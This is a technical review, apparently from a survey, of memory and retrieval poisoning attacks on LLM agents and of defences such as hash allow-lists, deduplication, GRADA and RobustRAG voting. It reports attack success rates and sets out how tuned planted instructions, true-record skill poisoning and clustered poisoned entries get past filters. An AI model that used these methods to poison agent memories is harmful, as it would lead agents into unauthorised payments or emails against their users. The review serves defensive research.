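The main test used 93 sequences, each with 3 to 35 tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace messaging. The attacker's goals included sending a particular email, making a small payment and recommending a particular hotel. Yang and colleagues compared a plain version of the planted text with a version tuned to each memory system. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did the tuning by revising the text over several rounds using results from separate practice tasks.

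The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna in per cent, with the plain text first and the tuned text second. "Stored" means that at least part of the planted text or its meaning was in memory after the session, as judged by a language model.

| Memory system | Main form of storage | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Attack carried out, share of later sessions | Attack carried out, share of runs |
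|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9 / 97.9 | 89.8 / 93.4 | 21.0 / 44.0 | 45.7 / 71.0 |
| Graphiti | Graph of entities and relations | 98.4 / 100 | 33.4 / 30.6 | 7.8 / 9.3 | 24.7 / 30.1 |
| Letta | Core memory, conversations and archive | 98.9 / 95.7 | 64.9 / 72.2 | 15.3 / 46.3 | 16.7 / 50.5 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8 / 77.4 | 56.7 / 71.7 | 7.9 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 39.8 |
| Memora | Facts linked to full sessions | 97.9 / 98.9 | 86.2 / 92.8 | 20.4 / 29.8 | 38.7 / 66.7 |

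Some memory systems filter out poison by accident. Mem0 extracts facts from a session, and in about 39% of runs with the plain text it stored none of the poison. Graphiti nearly always stored the poison, but it retrieves short facts about how things are related rather than the original text, and these facts often left the poison out. A-MEM and Memora can return much of the original session, which makes them more useful for recalling details but also more exposed to poisoning.

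With the plain text, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 14% to 24% of the sessions that retrieved poison. Tuning the text raised this to between 29% and 64%. For Letta, most of the gain came because the agent followed retrieved poison more often. That rate rose from 23.6% to 64.1%, while retrieval rose by only 7 points.

The attack often took effect only after a delay. With tuned text and A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 19.4% of the sessions in which it first read the poison, but 71.0% of runs contained at least one later success. With Graphiti, the figures were 4.3% and 30.1%. A security test that stops after that first session would miss most of these attacks.

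Letta includes a block of core memory in every prompt, whatever the query, so poison that reaches this block doesn't need to resemble the query. With the plain text, the attack worked in 16.7% of runs and 15.3% of all later sessions, so a successful attack probably affected nearly every later session in its run.

### How often the poison produced new records

Yang and colleagues provide direct evidence that one bad record can produce others. They distinguish persistence, in which a session retrieves an entry from the original poisoning, from propagation, in which it retrieves a poisoned entry that the system created or rewrote later. Among sessions that retrieved any poison, propagation occurred in 18% to 40% with the plain text and 37% to 63% with the tuned text, depending on the memory system.

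The later entries usually appeared in prompts alongside the original poison. Sessions that retrieved only later entries made up less than 1% of the total in Letta with tuned text and at most 18% in any system. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the attack would have continued if someone had deleted the original.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries may make an instruction look like an established practice. Systems with more propagation after tuning also had more attacks. But the attacks could be causing the propagation, because each time the agent carries out the attack, it creates a session that may become a new poisoned entry. Separating the two explanations would require removing the later entries and testing whether the agent still follows the original one.

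### Small memories make retrieval easy

Retrieval rates in the main test were high partly because most of the memories were tiny. A-MEM stores each session as one note and retrieves five notes. In the first five sessions after the poisoning, the memory holds five notes or fewer, so any selection rule would return the poisoned one. Given the lengths of the task sequences, drawing five notes at random would have retrieved the original poisoned note in about 82% of later sessions. The measured rates of 90% and 93%, which also count later copies, are only slightly higher.

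The gap between similarity retrieval and random selection widens in larger memories. Yang and colleagues also ran 31 longer sequences that mixed the four kinds of task, with up to 60 sessions each. Random selection would have found the original poisoned note in about 50% of later sessions, while A-MEM retrieved poison in 70%. They then repeated these sequences after filling the memory with an average of 48 ordinary conversations. If each conversation became one note, random selection would have found the original note in only 8% of sessions, but A-MEM retrieved poison in 38%. Similarity retrieval therefore went from returning poison about 1.4 times as often as chance to almost five times as often, although some of that advantage may come from copies of the original note. Yang and colleagues did not make this comparison, which is based on their sequence lengths and retrieval rates.

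Even so, the overall danger fell as the memory filled up. The next table gives the percentage of later sessions in which GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the attack. The first two columns of figures are for the tuned text.

| Memory system | One kind of task, poisoned at the start | One kind of task, poisoned halfway | Mixed tasks, empty memory | Mixed tasks after earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
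| A-MEM | 44.0 | 31.9 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 9.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 46.3 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 29.8 | 23.4 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

The timing of the poisoning mattered most for Letta. The poison easily entered its core block when the memory was empty, but existing memories apparently kept it out. Mem0 was the only system in which poisoning halfway through had a larger effect than poisoning at the start.

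An attack with a low success rate per session can still succeed at some point in many runs. With earlier conversations in memory, the attack worked in only 5.3% of Memora's later sessions, but 45.2% of runs had at least one later session where it worked. For a goal such as an unauthorised payment, one success may be enough. The poisoning also had little effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed in these runs, so a user might not notice the attack.

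The mixed sequences also show that an agent can retrieve poison without following it. When a task belonged to a different domain from the attacker's goal, A-MEM retrieved poison in 66% of sessions, but the agent followed the retrieved poison only 5% of the time. For example, an instruction about payments may reach the prompt of a travel task without affecting it. For tasks in the same domain as the attacker's goal, the figures were 82% and 27%.

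### Differences between models

Yang and colleagues tuned the text for GPT-5.6-Luna, then reused it on three other models. The table gives the percentage of later sessions in which an attack succeeded, for the test with one kind of task per sequence.

| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 33.9 |
| Graphiti | 9.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
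| Letta | 46.3 | 4.9 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Memora | 29.8 | 48.7 | 38.8 | 31.7 |

Graphiti had the lowest rate with all four models, while A-MEM and Memora stayed above 20% with each. Letta's rate varied far more between models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved poison in every later session, but the attack worked in only 15.1% of them. The attack worked three times as often with GPT-5.6-Luna, even though Letta retrieved poison less often.

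Yang and colleagues also changed the model that writes the memories, so these differences don't come only from how each model responds to poison. A model could appear safer because it summarises a session differently. At least three of the four models are small or fast versions, so the results provide little evidence about the largest models.

Unlike the worked examples in a demonstration pool, the text an attacker plants in MemoryDojo is an instruction, which the memory may keep as a fact, a preference or part of a session record. The results are good evidence about how poison enters, spreads through and leaves a memory, but weaker evidence about how readily a model copies a false solution. One poisoned tool result can also create more than one poisoned entry. Letta, for example, can store the same text in both its core memory and its archive.

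### From single episodes to general skills

So far, the agent has mostly reused records of particular events, which Xiong and colleagues call episodic memory. They distinguish it from procedural memory, which holds rules and procedures. Some newer agents turn episodic memory into procedural memory. In these agents, a language model reads several successful episodes and writes a skill, which is a general instruction for future tasks.

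For example, a customer-service agent might have five records in which it correctly refunded a small purchase without asking a manager. Used as demonstrations, the records show that the amounts were small. But if the agent summarizes them as the skill "refund purchases without asking a manager", it loses that condition and may apply the skill to a large purchase. Checking the records one at a time would find no error, because each one is accurate.

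An attack may also need more poisoned entries to influence a skill. One episode can be enough to influence a similar task, but a skill usually draws on several episodes, so a single poisoned one may not affect it. Once a skill has formed, however, it can affect many more tasks than any single episode, and some systems put their skills in every prompt. Deleting the original episodes wouldn't necessarily change the skill.

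*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this stage with six current models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. It compared memories formed from pairs of histories that differed in one respect, such as which true records the system kept. It counted an attack only if the model had acted correctly both without a memory and with the clean one. True records of successful tasks could lead to bad behaviour when the surrounding context or the choice of records changed. In some cases, reordering the same records was enough. These were controlled comparisons, and an attacker may not be able to control the order or selection of records in a real system.

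*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on two systems that write skills, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill. In a preliminary test of two earlier attacks, the systems rejected 24 of 36 attempts, kept part of the attacker's intended behaviour in 9 and all of it in 3. Those 3 all came from the same combination of attack and system.

The paper's own attack, which uses only records of tasks that really succeeded, reached a success rate of 95.71%, counting the specific failures that the attacker's chosen behaviour should cause. This was the best result among six combinations of system and dataset, and the others ranged from 17.86% to 73.68%. In that best combination, the two earlier attacks reached 93.55% and 84.41%. One of them had produced no complete successes in 18 preliminary attempts, so the preliminary test may understate what earlier attacks can do.

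The number of records made a large difference. In the best combination, success rose from 23.5% with five records to 73.5% with ten and 95.71% with fifteen. On a programming dataset with the same system, the rates were 13.8%, 14.3% and 36.6%. These counts aren't comparable to a few poisoned entries in a large pool, because the attacker appears to have chosen all the records the system used to write the skill.

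Zhang and colleagues make a strong assumption about the attacker, who can't change the records but can choose which true ones the system learns from and add notes to them. An outsider who can only submit ordinary tasks couldn't choose the records or add notes. The notes mattered a great deal in at least one case. On a dataset of language-reasoning questions, AutoSkill's accuracy was 94% without an attack, 24% under the full attack and 96% when the researchers removed the notes.

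## Which selection rules and pool checks limit the damage?

Poisoned entries can be hard to recognise, so the most dependable defence is to limit how many of them can affect one answer. If the model answers separately from each retrieved example and the system takes a majority vote, a few poisoned examples can't overturn a clear majority. The vote fails when most of the retrieved examples are poisoned, so the system must also limit how many entries each source can add to a prompt. Researchers have tested most of these defences on retrieved documents rather than demonstrations.

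### Write permissions and records of origin

The simplest check is to let only trusted people add entries. This would stop an outsider from planting labelled reviews directly, but it rules out pools built from public posts or users' queries. It also doesn't protect an agent that stores its own work, because the agent has permission to write and may save harmful text from a web page. So the developer needs to record where each entry's content came from, not just which program saved it.

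*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found much less research on protecting stored knowledge than on attacking it. Of the 64 attack papers it covers, 42 mainly target the knowledge base. Only four defence papers focus mainly on the knowledge base, and two of those are about tracing a harmful answer back to the passages that caused it.

One way to check a document's origin is to compare its hash with a list of hashes of approved documents. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing the file almost always changes the code. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several layers of defence on a system that answers questions about building rules. The most effective layer excluded any document whose hash wasn't on the list, and no passage from a poisoned document got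 past it. The attacks that still succeeded used descriptions that the system had extracted from the documents while indexing them, because the filter didn't cover those descriptions. An agent's memory would have the same gap if the developer checked stored records but not the summaries or skills derived from them.

A hash shows only that an entry hasn't changed since someone approved it, so it would reveal a label flipped in a stored review but not an error that was there from the start. The filter also can't tell a poisoned new document from a genuine new regulation, because neither is on the list yet. Someone still has to judge each new entry, which is difficult when the pool grows with every task. Automatic checks, such as perplexity filters and paraphrasing, had mixed results in the earlier experiments.

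### Removing near-duplicates

An attacker may plant several versions of the same entry to take several places in one prompt. If the developer deletes near-duplicates, one version remains and clean entries can take the other places.

Entries that are all very close to one query can't be very far from each other. If two entries each have a cosine similarity of at least $c$ to the query, where $c$ is positive, then

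$$\cos(x_1, x_2) \ge 2c^2 - 1$$

For $c = 0.95$, the minimum is 0.805. A rule that deletes one of any two entries with a similarity above 0.8 would therefore leave only one entry this close to the query, but it would probably delete many clean reviews too. With a cutoff of 0.95, an attacker could in principle place five entries around the query that are different enough to survive. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) studies poisoned passages written to differ in style, wording and how they support a false answer, and tests them against several kinds of defence.

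The developer also has to decide which of two near-duplicates to keep. If the newer one replaces the older one, an attacker can remove a correct example by submitting a close copy with a false output. Keeping the older one prevents this. Two nearly identical inputs with different outputs are worth checking by hand.

### Diversity rules

A diversity rule applies a similar idea at selection and leaves the pool unchanged. One common version, called maximal marginal relevance, picks entries one at a time. If $S$ is the set already chosen, the next entry is the one with the highest value of

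$$\lambda \, s(q, x) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{x_j \in S} s(x, x_j)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the query $q$, the second penalises similarity to an entry already in the prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and a poisoned entry with a similarity of 0.95 to the query is selected first. A near-copy of it, with a similarity of 0.98 to the first entry, scores 0.18. A clean entry with a similarity of 0.80 to the query and 0.65 to the first entry scores 0.22, so it is selected second. But if the attacker rewrites the copy so that its similarity to the first entry falls to 0.82, the copy scores 0.24 and is selected instead of the clean entry.

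Even when the rule works, the first poisoned entry stays in the prompt. That entry alone could do harm, since the ICLPoison results suggest that one poisoned demonstration among five can lower accuracy substantially. The rule also excludes some close matches, which are valuable in tasks such as writing database queries.

No published experiment appears to test a diversity rule on a poisoned demonstration pool. The nearest evidence comes from *GuardRAG* (2026), which retrieves extra documents, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and drops suspicious groups. This filtering reduced attack success on three question-answering datasets without extra calls to the language model. The method is less reliable when the system retrieves only a few poisoned documents, because they may not form a recognisable group. It may also drop genuine documents that agree closely with each other.

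### Influence scores

Similarity rules usually ignore an entry's output. An influence score includes the output when estimating whether the entry would help a model answer a set of trusted examples, called the validation set. *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis* (M.S., Van and Wu, 2024) presents a method of this kind, InfICL, for text classification.

A language model first turns the pool entries and validation examples into embeddings. The developer then trains a small classifier on the pool's embeddings and labels. For each pool entry $z$, the method estimates how the classifier's error on the validation set $V$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training:

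$$\text{Inf}(z) = \left[ \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \nabla L(v, \hat\theta) \right]^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

$\hat\theta$ is the classifier's trained parameters, and $L$ is its loss, a measure of error. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how changing the parameters would change the loss, and $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss. The score is positive when learning from $z$ would also reduce the validation loss. For example, if the classifier has one parameter, $H = 2$, and the average validation gradient is 0.4, an entry with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.1. If a wrong label reversed that gradient, the entry would score −0.1. InfICL puts the highest-scoring entries from each class into the prompt.

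On Cola, with 32 demonstrations, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 73.0% with the highest-scoring entries, 71.8% with middling ones and 64.3% with the lowest-scoring ones. With eight demonstrations, the gap between the highest and lowest was only 2.7 points. M.S. and colleagues used ordinary datasets and didn't test the method against an adversary.

The method seems best suited to detecting wrong labels that would cause errors on many queries. It could easily miss a clean-label backdoor such as ICLAttack, because the poisoned entries have correct labels and the validation set doesn't contain the trigger. It could also miss an attack on a rare topic. The validation sets had 85 examples for Cola and 200 for SST2, so a topic making up 0.5% of queries would appear about once in the larger set. The classifier also learns from the pool, so enough poison could distort the scores.

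InfICL normally uses the same demonstrations for every query, so an attacker gains nothing by placing an entry near one query, but a poisoned entry with a high influence score affects every answer. M.S. and colleagues suggest a version that combines influence with similarity to the query, which would restore some of the advantage of placing entries near a query. They also expect entries in sparse parts of the embedding space to have more influence because few others can replace them. This might help attacks such as AgentPoison, which places entries away from clean ones.

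InfICL is much faster than methods that repeatedly test sets of demonstrations on the language model. In one comparison on Cola, it took 10 minutes, while another influence method took 3.5 hours and two others took more than 80 hours each. But if an agent's pool changes after every task, the developer would have to keep updating the scores.

### Comparing retrieved documents with each other

In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) look for documents that resemble the query but not the other search results. In their data, average similarity was 0.82 between genuine documents and 0.35 between poisoned and genuine ones.

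GRADA retrieves ten documents instead of five and links each pair with a weight of

$$w_{ij} = \max\bigl(s(x_i, x_j) - \alpha\,[s(x_i, q) + s(x_j, q)],\; 0\bigr)$$

The subtracted term penalises similarity to the query, and Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4. Their most effective version, described here, measures similarity with BM25. Each document then repeatedly passes most of its score to the documents it is linked to, as in PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. The five highest-scoring documents go into the prompt.

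The main tests used one poisoned document per question. Besides PoisonedRAG, they covered prompt injection, where the document contains instructions for the model, and Phantom, which uses a trigger. The table gives GPT-3.5-Turbo's results in per cent, without and with GRADA.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG success | Prompt injection success | Phantom success | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
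| NQ | 55.7 / 3.0 | 98.0 / 2.0 | 88.7 / 0.0 | 58.6 / 62.0 |
| MS-MARCO | 46.5 / 8.5 | 88.0 / 1.0 | 67.7 / 0.0 | 76.0 / 75.3 |
| HotpotQA | 59.0 / 10.0 | 100.0 / 27.0 | 99.0 / 23.0 | 64.3 / 50.0 |

According to the abstract, attack success on NQ fell by up to 80%, but some reported reductions are larger. For example, the success rate of prompt injection on NQ fell by 96 percentage points.

GRADA adds only about 0.05 seconds per query. Its main drawback is lower accuracy on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. These documents may not resemble one another, so GRADA may remove some that the model needs. Accuracy on clean HotpotQA data fell by 14.3 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and by 28 points, from 60% to 32%, for Llama-3.1-70B.

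Ordinary reranking, which scores each document against the query, helped much less. The better of two rerankers only reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ from 55.7% to 46.5%. Nie and colleagues found that combining reranking with chunking reduced attack success much more, though not for an attack designed to survive both.

### Several similar poisoned entries

Zheng and colleagues planted only one document because they assumed that a clustering step would merge similar poisoned ones first. Without that step, several similar entries could support each other. The scoring rule shows how:

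$$s_i = \frac{1-d}{n} + d \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{jk}} \, s_j, \qquad d = 0.85$$

With ten documents, one with no links scores 0.015. If two poisoned documents are linked only to each other, each passes 85% of its score to the other, and both end up with 0.1. That equals the average score of the other eight documents if they are all linked among themselves. The strength of the link between the poisoned documents doesn't matter unless the query penalty has reduced it to zero. Adding a second poisoned document could therefore move the first from the bottom of the ranking to the middle.

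This calculation isn't in the paper, but one of the paper's experiments is consistent with it. When five of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned, GRADA removed only 38% of the poisoned ones, leaving about three, enough to form a majority of the prompt. GRADA still reduced attack success by 27%, so several similar entries weaken the defence but don't defeat it completely.

GRADA may also work less well on demonstrations. In a pool of film reviews, clean entries also resemble the query, so the penalty would affect them too. If the attacker changes only a stored review's label, comparing the inputs won't detect the change.

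### One vote per example

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method that keeps poisoned passages from influencing how the model reads the others. It gives the model one retrieved passage at a time and then combines the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. A developer could do the same with demonstrations by sending the query with one example in each prompt.

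Suppose that $k$ clean examples would give the leading answer $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$. If an attacker replaces or alters $m$ examples, each change can take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up. In the worst case, the totals become $a - m$ and $b + m$, so the winner stays the same whenever

$$a - b > 2m$$

For nine examples split 8 to 1, the lead is 7 and the vote tolerates three poisoned examples. Three could narrow the vote to 5 to 4 at worst, but a fourth could reverse it to 4 to 5. If the split is 5 to 4, a single poisoned example could reverse the result.

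An operator can also apply the same limit to an observed result. If the vote is 8 to 1 and at most three votes could be poisoned, clean examples would have produced the same winner. The winner may still be wrong, since the model can also make mistakes with clean examples. Xiang and colleagues state the condition for added passages differently, requiring a lead of more than $m$ among the votes that the attacker can't affect.

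This guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. In a multiple-choice test with ten passages, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 79% without voting and 78% with it. Xiang and colleagues proved that the answers to 69% of the questions would stay correct if any one passage were poisoned.

Free text is harder to combine because two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, then asks the model to answer from those alone. Another adds up the model's probabilities for each next token. The guarantee covered only 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. In tests, attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time with these methods, compared with up to 97% without a defence. Neither method offers an obvious way to combine several computer programs into one that works.

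### What separate answers cost

On Xiang and colleagues' hardware, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. The increase stayed below tenfold because each prompt was much shorter. Zheng and colleagues measured a far larger slowdown for the keyword version with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which took 12.6 seconds per question compared with about one second for GRADA. In their tests, the keyword version also lowered accuracy on clean MS-MARCO questions from 76% to 59%.

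The loss could be greater with demonstrations, because several examples together can show a pattern that none of them shows alone. For example, a prompt with one positive review doesn't show the model what a negative one looks like. If the model copies the label of the example in its prompt, the vote only counts the labels of the nearest neighbours. If it ignores the example, poison has little effect, but the pool is also of little use.

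A compromise is to put several examples in each prompt and give each group one vote. Nine unanimous single-example votes would tolerate four poisoned examples, but the same nine examples in groups of three give only three votes, so a unanimous result tolerates one poisoned group. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, using groups of three recovered a 7-point loss in accuracy for Mistral-7B but weakened the guarantee.

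### Limiting entries from each source

Chen and colleagues object that isolating and combining answers would hardly stop AgentPoison, because all the retrieved entries can be poisoned, which would give the attacker control of every vote. Other defences have the same weakness. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes outliers with a mathematical guarantee that holds only if most of the retrieved documents are clean. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) checks documents when they enter the store, at retrieval and when the model answers, but the last two checks recover the correct answer only if poisoned documents are a minority.

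One defense is to cap the number of entries each source can contribute to a prompt. If the cap is $c$ and the attacker controls $r$ sources, the attacker can poison at most $cr$ votes and can't change the winner if its lead exceeds $2cr$. With a cap of one, for example, an attacker with three sources can't change an 8 to 1 result. Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of corrupted passages before the vote, but there appears to be no published test of a cap for this purpose.

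The cap works only if sources are hard to fake, since an attacker who can open five accounts could still win a vote among nine examples. In an agent's memory, the source should be the user, web page or tool result behind each record, because otherwise every record would count as coming from the agent. Summaries and copies of a record would have to keep its source. The cap also excludes useful examples when one reliable source provides most of the pool.

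Even with a cap, AgentPoison might leave the system without a clear majority, because the clean examples retrieved for a triggered query may be irrelevant to it. If their votes split 5 to 3 and the one poisoned example adds a vote to the minority, the final count is 5 to 4. The correct answer could still win, but the operator couldn't rule out that a single poisoned vote had decided the result.
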